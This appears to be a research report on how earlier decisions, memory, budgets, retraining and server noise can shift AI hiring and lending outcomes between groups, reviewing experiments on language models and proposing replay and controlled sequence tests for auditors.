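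Bodigutla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure Inference as Memory*, tested a software memory that infers rules from a simulated recruiter's decisions. If the recruiter first turned down candidates in the wrong city and later accepted some, the software could infer that location had become flexible. One version trained a language model to write such rules, rewarding it for how many of the recruiter's later decisions they predicted. In a test of 20 cases, 10 lacked enough evidence for an answer, and this version correctly declined to answer only 6 of those. The simulation's five preferences included location and visa sponsorship, which can stand in for ethnicity and national origin, but not sex or race.

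Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, studied gender directly. They built a recruiting agent with 1,000 simulated recruiters, gave each a memory of past selections, and had GPT-4.1 rank 20 candidates using that memory. They scored each ranking by the share of attention that went to men, with higher places counting for more, from about 14% of the total for first place down to about 3% for twentieth.

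In one experiment, each list contained ten men and ten women, and men received 0.52 or 0.53 of the attention before the agent used its memory. After the agent used memory to rank the candidates, men's share was 0.58 for recruiters whose memory held selections of men and 0.40 for those whose memory held selections of women. When the agent also used memory to search for candidates, men's shares were 0.69 and 0.21, respectively. The agent appears to have continued the recruiter's past choices, which is the opposite of licensing.

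However, Gharat and colleagues based the recruiters' memories on the real mix of men and women in each profession, so a memory full of women usually belonged to someone hiring for a job that many women do. Even a search without any memory gave men 0.83 of the attention in one set of cases and 0.61 in the other. GPT-4.1 may also have ranked women higher in those professions because of the profession itself, and the experiments did not include ranking without memory. Testing the same job and candidates with two different memories would show whether the memory itself affects the results.

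The agent's intermediate text offers more direct evidence. In the version that could use gender from memory, 60.5% of the search instructions the agent wrote for itself mentioned a gender preference. Removing explicit signs of gender from the memories and the candidates' biographies weakened the pattern but left words such as "actress" and "husband". An auditor can search the logs for such phrases, but finding none is weak reassurance, because *MEMORIES THAT DISCRIMINATE* warns that a model's safeguards may miss a biased reading of memory when the text contains no openly stereotyped phrase.

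### Budgets, places and balancing rules

Totals and counters are a much simpler kind of state, and they can produce a sequence effect even when the scoring model never changes. Suppose a lender has a fixed sum to lend each month, and its software raises the cut-off score from 620 to 660 as the money runs down. Of every 100 applicants in each group, 70 from group A and 60 from group B score at least 620, while 55 and 30 score at least 660. Group B's impact ratio therefore falls from 0.86 early in the month to 0.55 late in the month.

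The rule ignores group membership, but it affects group B more because many of that group's applicants score between the two cut-offs. An auditor would see a licensing pattern caused by the budget. The same pattern can appear when an employer has few places left, or when software moves its cut-off after every decision to keep the selection rate near a target.

The lender often applies the cut-off in its own software, so the company that supplied the scoring model may not know that one decision affects the next. An auditor who tests only the supplier's model would miss this effect, because the model keeps no state between decisions.

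A rule that balances a shortlist by group depends on who is already on it. Suppose an employer wants at least four women on a list of ten, and its software lowers the pass mark for women from 70 to 65 until it has chosen four. A woman who scores 67 gets in if the list has three women but not if it has four. If the employer instead reserves four places for women, no man can get in, whatever his score, once the list has six men. Both rules are designed to affect women and men differently, and an auditor who knows the count before each decision can predict their effects exactly.

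### Retraining on past decisions

Retraining carries decisions forward more slowly. If a developer trains a new version of a model to imitate the old one's decisions, the new version learns any quirks in them too. The effect lasts until the developer replaces the weights, and the replacement may learn from the same decisions again.

Training on outcomes instead of decisions helps correct wrong approvals but not wrong refusals. If a lender approves too many risky applicants, it will see them default, and the next model can learn from that. But applicants who are refused a loan produce no repayment record, so the lender doesn't find out which of them would have repaid. If a model underestimates how likely people in group B are to repay, it will refuse some of the applicants whose repayment records would have corrected the error.

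A model is fixed between updates, so testing one version will not reveal this kind of effect. The auditor has to train two copies of the model on records that differ only in the decisions of interest, then give both copies the same files. This takes little compute for a small credit model but may be impractical for a large language model. Not every stored decision is used for training. Xu and colleagues say that LinkedIn does not use the Hiring Assistant's memory to train models that generate content.

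### Variation that comes from the server

Some variation looks as if it comes from state but has another cause. Identical requests to a language model often get different answers even when its temperature is set to zero, which makes it choose the most probable next word every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He, traces most of the difference to how servers group requests.

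Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds things up. When two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one wins, and everything after that word may change too. (Engineers call these groups batches, but they are requests that happen to arrive together, unlike a batch of applicants.)

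Horace He gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When He used replacement routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests are processed together, all 1,000 texts were identical.

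These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds to do what the ordinary software did in 26. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may explain why these methods are largely confined to debugging and verification. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can also alter responses. The problem is worst for models that write out their reasoning first, because an early difference has more text in which to grow.

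According to He, other people's requests affect the result only through their number, not their content. *DiFR* (2025) describes a possible exception in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. If those parts have limited capacity, the route a request takes can depend on what else the server is processing.

Variation caused by server load isn't state, because the server keeps nothing from earlier applicants. It could still look like a sequence effect if the load follows the order of the applications, as it might in the rush before a deadline. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) separates this variation from differences between runs under identical conditions. An auditor who doesn't control the server usually can't tell the two apart and has to measure their combined size.

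### A replay test

The way to separate state from noise is to submit the same file many times under different histories, then check whether the results differ more than they do under one history. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or replaying everything else that the model receives, since otherwise a repeated run is a different experiment. For a hiring or lending system, the test could go as follows:

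1. Save a copy of the system's state, including its conversation, memory, counters and budget. Note the model version and settings, and record the responses of any outside service, such as a credit bureau.
2. Choose a file near the cut-off. A history is unlikely to change the result for an outstanding applicant or a hopeless one.
3. Prepare two histories of equal length, A and B, that differ only in the earlier decisions under test.
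4. Restore the saved copy, load history A, submit the file and record the score and decision. Restore the copy again before every run, because otherwise the test file becomes part of the next run's history.
5. Do the same with history B, mixing the A and B runs in random order so that a busy hour on the server affects both.
6. Compare the gap between A and B with the variation among runs under A alone.
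7. If the gap is too large for chance, repeat the test with one store emptied at a time. If the gap disappears only when the auditor empties the memory, it depends on the memory.

Without the repeated runs in steps 4 and 5, an auditor can easily mistake random variation for a sequence effect. Suppose a system with no state accepts one borderline file 60% of the time, at random. If the auditor runs it once after each history, the two decisions will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Ten runs after each history are still too few, because two sets of ten runs from this system will differ by three or more acceptances about a quarter of the time. The auditor might get eight acceptances after history A and five after history B, and wrongly conclude that the system had become stricter.

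| Hypothetical test | Accepted after A | Accepted after B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state, 10 runs each | 8 (80%) | 5 (50%) | 30 points |
| No state, 200 runs each | 121 (60.5%) | 118 (59%) | 1.5 points |
| State, 200 runs each | 122 (61%) | 88 (44%) | 17 points |

With 200 runs under each history, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 10 points less than 5% of the time, and a gap of 17 points less than once in a thousand. So the smallest gap in the table counts as noise and the 17-point gap as evidence of state. The 30-point gap is the largest of the three, but it comes from only ten runs. Smaller effects need more runs to detect. The auditor needs nearly 400 runs under each history to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50%.

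An operator who can fix both the random draws and the arithmetic can remove all the noise. Every run under history A will then give the same answer, and any difference under history B must come from the history. However, a single changed decision may only mean that two answers were nearly tied, in which case an extra comma might have had the same effect. The auditor still needs many files and several wordings of each history to show that the earlier decisions made the difference. A finding of no difference applies only to the histories tested. For example, if every history stops at three selections, the test won't detect a counter that triggers after the fourth.

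### Logs and access

The reliability of a replay test depends on how closely the auditor's copy matches the real system, and most operators will have to plan ahead to provide that copy. Hydari and Iqbal advise logging the full context that the software builds for the model, the model's output, each action and its result, any retries or safety checks, and every update to the state. They warn that auditors often can't tell from the final answer alone where a difference began. Operators of hiring and lending systems also need to record the totals and rules kept outside the model.

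| What the auditor lacks | What the auditor cannot establish |
|---|---|
| The order and time of decisions | Whether real decisions show any sequence effect |
| The full text sent to the model | Whether two answers differ because of their inputs or by chance |
| The memory as it stood at the time | What the agent had inferred before it decided |
| The cut-off, budget, places and group counts at each decision | Whether the model changed its scores or a rule changed the outcome |
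| Model versions and training records | Whether past decisions shaped the current model |
| A copy that the auditor can reset | Whether a history caused a change or only came before it |

Xu and colleagues report that LinkedIn's memory system already returns the ID of each entry used for an answer, and an auditor could ask for those IDs. But the system rebuilds entries as new interactions arrive, so LinkedIn would also have to keep the old versions to show what an entry contained when the system gave the answer.

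An auditor with only an ordinary customer account can still test a conversation, because she can write the history herself. Testing memory with such an account is much harder. A new account has no past projects, so its results may not apply to a recruiter who has used the product for a year. If the account draws on a company-wide memory that she can't see or reset, that memory will be present in every run under both histories, so comparing them won't reveal its effect.

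## What language models do after a run of earlier decisions

Earlier decisions in a prompt can change what a language model decides next, but it is much less clear whether they change the gap between groups in hiring or lending. A direct test would give a model a history of fair, neutral or biased decisions and then have it assess matched applicants from different groups. No published experiment appears to have done this. Researchers have tested parts of it, using moral stories, runs of yes and no verdicts, earlier scores, example cases and simulated hiring. Several found consistency patterns, but none has shown a licensing pattern between groups.

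### After reading about good or bad conduct

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, tested language models directly for moral licensing, using a set of questions called MoralLedger. In each prompt, the model played a person such as Alex. One line described something Alex had done the week before, which human raters had judged good, bad or morally neutral. The model then had to make an unrelated choice. In one case, a utility company had credited Alex €30 by mistake, and Alex could return all, half or none of it.

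The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each option. They rotated the option letters so that a preference for "A" could not affect the result. Their main comparison used 120 pairings of a set of histories with a choice, across eight open-weight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The table shows how many percentage points each history moved the probability of the most moral option.

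| Model | Good history compared with neutral | Bad history compared with neutral | Good history compared with bad (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 | −5.6 | +15.4 (6.8 to 24.6) |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 | −2.2 | +5.3 (0.9 to 10.2) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 | −1.9 | +5.2 (2.4 to 8.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 | −1.0 | +5.1 (1.6 to 9.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 | +4.3 (−2.0 to 11.4) |
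| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 | +2.4 (0.5 to 4.5) |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1) |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 (−0.2 to 0.4) |

Good conduct made the moral choice more likely in all eight models, which is a consistency pattern, although three of the increases could be due to chance. Bad conduct did not reliably change the probability in any model. The gap between good and bad histories was statistically significant in five models. The results also limit how large any licensing effect could be on these questions, because no model's 95% interval includes a drop of more than 2 points after good conduct.

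More good deeds usually had a larger effect. La Cava and Tagarelli put three stories in each prompt, with one, two or all three describing good deeds. In five models, the shift grew with each additional good deed.

Some of the shift may come from the positive tone of the text, whoever it describes. Two further tests suggest this, and they make it doubtful that the models were keeping up a good character. In one, the researchers gave the good deed to a different named person. The effect shrank reliably in four models, but more than half of it remained in Gemma 2 9B (measured in log odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%). In the other, they replaced the good deed with a pleasant event of no moral significance. The good deed had a reliably larger effect than the pleasant event in only two of the eight models.

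A history can also change a model's internal activity without changing its choices much. La Cava and Tagarelli found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished good histories from neutral ones in every model, including OLMo 2 7B, whose choices barely changed after a good history. When they added this pattern while a model read a neutral history, the moral choice became up to 17.1 points more likely. In seven models, adding the pattern had a larger effect than the written good deed. So a model whose history doesn't affect its answers to one set of questions might still respond to that history on another.

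These choices differ greatly from hiring decisions. The history was a sentence about a character, and the model had made none of the earlier decisions itself. There were no applicants, and even the fairness questions concerned how much credit or money the character should take, so they cannot reveal discrimination between groups.

The choices were also unusually clear. The prompt stated that the €30 credit was plainly an error and easy to correct. Monin and Miller expected licensing only when the next act was open to interpretation, as a choice between two similar applicants often is. Later research on people has not supported that distinction, but nobody has ruled it out for language models. Consistency over a refund is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a borderline job application.

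### After mostly yes or mostly no verdicts

A recruiter who pastes applications into one chat creates a history of verdicts. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested such histories on twelve models, though not in hiring. The models answered one of three yes-or-no questions: whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. Each question had 21 test items.

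Temkit tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which their developers have since replaced with newer models. Each model saw each item either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with their verdicts. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit ran each condition ten times and collected 84,088 responses.

The most common verdict on an item changed in 15.3% of the test cells, where a cell is one item given to one model after one type and length of history. It changed in 29.3% of cells for code, 10.9% for comments and 6.4% for meals.

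Some of these changes must be random, and Temkit does not report how many. However, the model had given mixed answers to the item on its own in only about 12% of the cells sorted by certainty. If half of those cells changed by chance, that would account for about 6% of cells, well below 15.3%.

Earlier decisions had the most effect on items where a model's answers already varied. The average score for these items on Temkit's measure of bias was about three times as far from zero as the average for items that got the same answer every time. In hiring, the items with varying answers would be the borderline applicants.

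On average, five earlier items had about the same effect as fifty, though Temkit did not test fewer than five. The content of those items mattered more than their number. For two models, Temkit replaced the earlier judgements about code with factual questions, such as what the capital of France is. This made the effect about six times smaller for GPT-4.1 Nano and two and a half times smaller for Llama 3.2 3B, so a long prompt alone does not explain most of it.

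### Which way the verdicts moved

Temkit's paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect. It defines the bias score as the probability of a target answer after a history, minus the probability of that answer without one. The target is "no" after a mostly-no or evenly split history, and "yes" after a mostly-yes history. A negative score after a mostly-no history should mean that the model became less likely to answer no, but the main text describes it as the model becoming more likely to answer no.

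| History | Average score | Meaning under the formula | Meaning in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly no | −0.113 | 11.3 points towards yes | 11.3 points towards no |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | 10.1 points towards yes | 10.1 points towards no |
| Mostly yes | +0.053 | 5.3 points towards yes | 5.3 points towards yes |

The formula and the main text imply opposite effects on an applicant who comes after ten rejections. If the formula is right, every kind of history made the models more lenient, and a run of rejections did so most, so the applicant would have a better chance. If the main text is right, the models tended to repeat the verdicts they had just seen, and rejections had the stronger effect, so the applicant would have a worse chance. The headline average of −0.054 does not show which is right, because it combines scores for "no" with scores for "yes".

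Some of the underlying data support the formula. Temkit measured the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano would begin its answer to the code questions with "yes". This probability was 13% without a history and rose after every history tested, including the mostly-no ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 14% without a history and also rose each time. The paper lists five forum comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected all ten times without a history and approved all ten times after a mostly-no history.

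That evidence covers only two models, and Temkit chose the five comments because they had moved so far. The direction is still unknown for the other ten models. Temkit has released the responses, so anyone could determine it by counting the yes and no answers.

The average effect is also sensitive to missing data. About 7% of responses did not give a clear yes or no. If all of them had gone against the reported effect, the standardised average would shrink from −0.17 to −0.025.

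Even a corrected count would not show why the verdicts changed. The scripted verdicts were accurate, so a history full of rejections was also full of bad code or offensive comments. A mediocre program may look better after ten terrible ones, and a model may also copy or avoid the word "no". To separate these explanations, a tester would have to change the earlier verdicts while keeping the earlier cases the same.

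Temkit let three models build up a history from their own answers. In one version, the models judged the good items first, then the ambiguous ones and then the bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. But the bad items came last, so the models might have rejected them anyway. When Temkit mixed good and bad items, the answers showed no significant drift through the conversation, although on average they still differed from the answers the models gave when they judged the same items on their own.

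Temkit, the study's author, lists hiring among the areas it did not test. The items included no information about groups, so the study could detect a sequence effect but not a group-specific one.

### After an earlier score for the same file

In a hiring process with several stages, a model may receive another screener's verdict along with the application. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tests whether an earlier score affects a new one. The bias is named after anchoring in people, whose estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one.

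Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts also labelled the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers chose that score at random from those below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text's quality.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when given the old score, label and attempt number. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. The whole drop can't be attributed to the old score, because the label and attempt number may have contributed.

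The size of the previous score did not always matter. In a close study of one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 reacted almost identically to previous scores of 1.0 and 3.9. On a summarisation task, it gave higher new scores when the previous score was higher. An auditor who tests only one previous score could miss either behaviour.

The researchers then used 441 real marketing messages that people had checked for compliance with a company's rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these when it saw only the message, but 25 when it also saw the wrong label. When the researchers supplied false labels for the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%.

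An instruction to ignore the old information prevented this fall in accuracy. A similar instruction did not help on the summarisation task, where GPT-4.1's scores dropped by 0.46 points with the instruction and 0.43 without it.

This experiment tested second looks at one case, so it provides little evidence about how a decision on one applicant affects the next. It is still relevant to appeals and later hiring stages. Suppose a screener wrongly rejects 100 people from group A and 200 from group B. A reviewer who corrects 22% of the errors in each group leaves 78 and 156 people wrongly rejected, a difference of 78. If seeing the earlier rejection reduces the correction rate to 11% for both groups, the difference grows to 89 because group B had more errors to correct.

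### When earlier cases push the next decision the other way

Language models can also respond to earlier decisions in ways other than copying them. In 2024 Nuo Chen and colleagues reported threshold priming in models that judged how relevant documents were to a search. The models gave later documents lower scores after seeing highly relevant ones, as if those had raised the standard, and higher scores after seeing poor ones.

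A hiring model that compared each applicant with earlier ones would be harder on whoever followed several excellent applicants. This effect would apply to everyone, but it could easily become group-specific if an employer's files arrived in clusters. In a cluster from a women's college, for example, strong women would mostly raise the standard for other women. An auditor might then see a pattern that looks like licensing but comes entirely from comparing qualifications.

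In 2024, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues ran a test closer to a selection process, in which models decided on student admissions one after another. According to Temkit's summary, the order and framing of earlier information systematically shifted the models' outputs. This makes an order effect in hiring plausible, but it does not show that accepting a student from one group changes the chances of the next student from that group.

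An Vo and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question repeatedly, with their previous answers visible. On questions that called for a random answer, such as picking a number, the models spread their choices more evenly than when they answered from scratch each time. The researchers used the difference between the two conditions to build B-score, a measure that flags answers that may result from bias.

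Spreading answers evenly is sensible when someone asks for random numbers, but in hiring it could reduce one bias and create another. Suppose a model usually picks the man from pairs of equally qualified applicants. After picking three men in a row, it might pick a woman, which would narrow the gap between men and women. But if it has just picked a woman, the same habit would make it pick a man next, which is a licensing pattern. Vo and colleagues tested repeated answers to one question, so it is unknown whether models do this with a queue of different applicants.

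### Histories that include groups

The closest evidence about lending comes from experiments on prompting. Developers often put a few solved cases into a prompt to show a model how to answer. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) varied how many of these examples showed a favourable outcome for men and for women. The tests included German Credit, a standard collection of loan records. In every model and dataset, a group's selection rate rose when more of its examples had favourable outcomes. Examples chosen at random made no significant difference.

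Once a model has seen women approved, it approves more women, which is evidence that it continues the pattern of earlier decisions. The groups the examples come from may also matter. In *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (2024), predictions of people's income were fairer when models were given examples from minority groups.

The outcomes attached to the examples also affect predictions. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023) reports that reversing them narrowed the gaps between groups in GPT-3.5's predictions but made the predictions much less accurate. A design in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) would help to separate the effect of the outcomes from the effect of which group the examples come from. All the examples come from the disadvantaged group, and either half or all of them have a favourable outcome. Because the group is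 the same in both conditions, any difference between them must come from the outcomes or the particular cases.

The developer supplies examples as correct answers, so a model that follows them is doing what the developer wants. The model has less reason to treat its own earlier decisions as a guide to the next one, and these experiments did not test whether it would.

Gharat and colleagues' recruiting agent ranked men higher when its memory contained a simulated recruiter's selections of men. A breakdown of the same data makes it less likely that the kind of job explains part of this result. Among searches that returned a fairly even mix of men and women, men's share of attention rose from 0.51 to 0.55 after ranking with a memory of men and fell from 0.48 to 0.33 with a memory of women. The jobs in these searches probably had a more even mix of men and women, but the experiment did not hold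 the job constant.

The agent also appears to have inferred gender preferences from the recruiters' records, even though the balance of men and women in them followed that of each profession. GPT-4.1 classified 73% of the written summaries of those records as describing a preference for or against one gender, and only 26% as stating that gender played no part. A recruiter who hires mostly women because most applicants are women could therefore end up with an assistant that treats this pattern as a preference for women.

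### When a model learns from its own hires

Only one of the group experiments gave models a history of their own decisions. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game that psychologists designed for people. In each of 40 rounds, the model chose one of four applicants for a job, each from a different invented group, such as the Tufa or the Weki. It then learned whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, so there was never a reason to prefer one group.

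The models nevertheless sorted the groups into different kinds of work. The researchers divided the jobs into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors, and measured how unevenly each group was spread across them. The index is

*SI* = 2 − average *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of a group's hires in one type of job, and the average covers all groups and runs of the game. A group spread evenly over the four types has an *H* of 2, which gives an index of 0. A group confined to one type has an *H* of 0 and an index of 2, and a group split equally between two types has an index of 1.

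| Who assigned the jobs | Index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Frontier models of 2025, average | 1.39 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because 40 hires rarely divide perfectly evenly.

The sorting probably arose because the models repeated whatever had worked. After a Tufa doctor succeeded, a model tended to hire another, so it got no evidence that a Weki doctor would have done just as well. Two findings support this explanation. The groups generally ended up in different jobs each time the researchers restarted the game, which would be unlikely if the models just associated certain names with certain work. The sorting also generally weakened when the researchers cut the chance of success to 10%, so that early choices usually failed.

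Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, it assigned groups to jobs more consistently from one game to the next than people did. Its index of 1.79 was among the highest, though some of that may reflect associations it already had with the names or the order of the applicants.

Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than earlier ones. Wu and colleagues note that newer models usually do better on standard bias tests, which present one prompt at a time. A developer who relied on those tests could conclude that a new model was fairer when it was actually more likely to develop a bias over a series of hires.

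The game still does not test for licensing. Every model started with an empty history and created its own, so the researchers could not compare a fair start with a biased one. The models also received immediate feedback on each hire, which a real screener might not get for months, if ever. Because the groups were invented, none had an existing disadvantage that a fair decision could license.

### What a direct test would have to combine

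The experiments differ most in where the history came from and whether they compared groups.

| Experiment | Source of the history | Compared groups? | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Cava and Tagarelli | One to three written deeds | No | Everyday moral choices |
| Temkit, main test | Scripted verdicts on other items | No | Judging code, comments and meals |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | Old score or label for the same text | No | Scoring texts and checking messages |
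| *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* | Examples supplied as correct | Yes | Predictions that include credit risk |
| Gharat and colleagues | A simulated recruiter's selections | Yes | Ranking job candidates |
| Wu and colleagues | The model's own hires and their results | Yes, invented ones | A hiring game |

*MEMORIES THAT DISCRIMINATE* describes bias studies of agents with memory as "largely absent", and histories that researchers deliberately make fair have been studied even less. A direct test would need a model's own verdicts on the kinds of applicants found in real hiring or lending, at least one fair and one neutral history, and matched applicants from two groups at the end of each history.

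What such a test would find cannot be predicted from the existing results. Suppose a model has just accepted two excellent women for engineering jobs, and the next applicant is a woman near the cut-off. Her chances improve if the model continues the pattern, as models did with the loan examples. They get worse if it spreads its choices evenly, as models did with random numbers, or if the two strong applications have raised its standard, though a higher standard would also hurt a man's chances. More than one of these effects could occur in the same model, and they might cancel out on average while still changing the outcome for particular applicants.

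## Designing a controlled sequence test

A controlled sequence test gives a system a history that the auditor has chosen, then has it decide on matched applicants from two groups. It extends the replay test, which runs one file after two histories, by adding groups and more kinds of history. An auditor would carry it out in this order:

1. Before collecting any data, write down the main comparison and the smallest change in the gap that would matter.
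2. Choose files near the cut-off and make a copy of each one for each group.
3. Write many versions of each kind of history.
4. Check that the test finds nothing when nothing differs, and that it finds a disparity added on purpose.
5. Run every copy after every kind of history, in random order, from a clean state each time.
6. Calculate the gap between groups after each history, subtract, and work out a margin of error that allows for repeated use of the same files and histories.
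7. Report the largest effect that the results can't rule out, especially if the test finds nothing.

### The difference between two gaps

Let *A* be the selection rate of the advantaged group and *B* that of the disadvantaged group, so that the gap is *A* − *B*. The test measures how much a fair history changes this gap compared with a neutral one:

*D* = (*A*₁ − *B*₁) − (*A*₀ − *B*₀)

The 1 marks the rates after the fair history, and the 0 marks those after the neutral one. Suppose a system accepts 50% of group A and 48% of group B after a neutral history, and 47% and 38% after a fair one. The gap grows from 2 points to 9, so *D* is 7 points. The subtraction removes both the original 2-point gap and the 3-point drop common to both groups. A positive *D* is a licensing pattern, and a negative *D* is a consistency pattern.

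The auditor has to test *D* itself. A significant gap after one history but not the other doesn't show that history matters. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists inferring a difference this way among the reasons so many underpowered studies seem to find one. Suppose the auditor collects 1,200 decisions after each history and finds a significant gap of 6 points after the fair history and a nonsignificant gap of 3 points after the neutral one. *D* is then 3 points with a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 4 points, so chance could easily explain it.

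Regression software can also mislead because many models of yes-or-no decisions work in log odds. As Uri Simonsohn pointed out on Data Colada in 2017, a difference of this kind can have one sign in log odds and the opposite sign in probabilities. If the two groups' rates rise from 50% and 40% to 90% and 82%, the gap narrows from 10 points to 8, but the ratio of the groups' odds grows from 1.5 to about 2. Percentage points are easier to interpret because they show how many applicants gain or lose a place.

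### Six histories

One fair history and one neutral history are enough to calculate *D*, but explaining it requires more histories. The table shows six, with invented results. Four of them include applicants, and each of those four has five applicants and two acceptances, so differences among them can't come from the overall acceptance rate.

| History | Contents | A | B | Gap | Change from neutral |
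|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The test file alone | 54% | 52% | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral | Five factual questions about forms | 50% | 48% | 2 | – |
| Fair acceptance | Two strong B applicants accepted, three weak A applicants rejected | 47% | 38% | 9 | +7 |
| Fair rejection | Two strong A applicants accepted, two weak B and one weak A rejected | 47% | 49% | −2 | −4 |
| Biased | Two weak A applicants accepted, two strong B and one weak A rejected | 47% | 50% | −3 | −5 |
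| No group signal | Fair acceptance, with names and other signs of group removed | 47% | 45% | 2 | 0 |

Comparing the empty history with the neutral one shows the effect of earlier text, whatever its content. Here, that text lowers both rates by 4 points. An auditor who used the empty history as her baseline might mistakenly attribute that drop to the earlier decisions. The neutral history uses factual questions because even a balanced set of verdicts changed the models' answers in Temkit's experiments.

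The history with no group signal contains the same verdicts but doesn't reveal who belonged to which group. After it, both rates fall by another 3 points because the system has become stricter overall, and the gap stays at 2 points. The extra widening after the fair acceptances must therefore depend on the group information. If the gap had widened here too, one likely cause would be that a stricter standard rejected more of group B's copies because the system already scored them slightly lower.

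The remaining comparisons help identify the cause. The next table shows how several possible causes would change the gap, compared with the neutral history.

| Possible cause | Fair acceptance | Fair rejection | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| General shift in strictness | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Balancing acceptances by group | Wider | Narrower | Narrower |
| Contrast with earlier applicants from the same group | Wider | Narrower | Wider |
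| Repeating each group's earlier verdicts | Narrower | Wider | Wider |
| Less restraint after being fair | Wider | Wider | Unchanged |

The invented results fit balancing. The gap widens after fair acceptances, which is a licensing pattern, but the system seems to be evening out acceptances between the groups, including after unfair decisions. Each group receives the same verdicts in the fair rejections as in the biased history, and the two histories differ only in whether the applicants deserved those verdicts. The gap narrows by about the same amount after both, so the fairness of the history probably made little difference. If it had narrowed only after the biased history, the cause might have been compensation, which La Cava and Tagarelli define as better conduct after a bad history than after a neutral one.

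Contrast is easy to mistake for licensing. In *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024) studied about 37,000 interviews for a German study grant and for jobs at a consulting company. The organisers had assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots almost at random. If the previous candidate got a "yes", the next one's chance of a "yes" fell by about 6 percentage points for the grant and 13 for the jobs. The drop was larger when the two candidates had more in common, such as their gender and field of study, although the evidence for this was weaker in the job interviews. A strong woman could therefore reduce the next woman's chances more than the next man's, even if the interviewer had no prejudice against women. The biased history helps to detect this, because its group B applicants are strong but rejected. Contrast would widen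 the gap because it depends on those applicants' quality, while balancing would narrow it because it depends on the verdicts.

The last row of the table is the least certain. In the original experiments on moral credentials, people earned them by choosing a woman or a Black man or by rejecting sexist statements. Nobody knows whether turning down a weak applicant from a disadvantaged group would have the same effect. An auditor could add a history in which the two strong, accepted applicants come from group A and the three weak ones from group B. The gap should narrow after this history if the system is balancing, but stay the same if a licence comes only from choosing group B applicants. A real system may combine several of these causes, so the results may not match any single row.

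### Choosing files and arranging the runs

Earlier decisions had the most effect on cases where Temkit's models already gave mixed answers, so the test needs borderline files. The auditor can't reliably pick them by reading them. When a model judged an item that Temkit had labelled ambiguous, it gave the same answer all ten times in 79% of cases. She can instead run each candidate file about 20 times without a history and keep the files that the system accepts between 30% and 70% of the time. Some files will land in that range by luck, so she needs fresh runs for the no-history comparison. She should also report how many real applicants are borderline, since the results may not apply to the rest.

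Each copy of a file needs its own run, as in the replay test. The auditor also has to make sure that no group or history gets better files than another. Vohra and Ravikiran made this mistake in one part of their audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, then found and published it. They had reworded the instructions for rating job applications from 1 to 5. Under one new wording, applications with White names averaged 3.43 and those with Black names 3.01, which looked like a large bias. But their schedule had matched names to applications in a regular cycle, so the Black names had landed on weaker applications. Those applications had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the ones with White names, so the new wording had almost no effect on the gap. A sequence test could go wrong in the same way if an auditor cycled through twelve files and six histories in step,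 because every file would get the same history each time. Running every file with every history avoids the problem.

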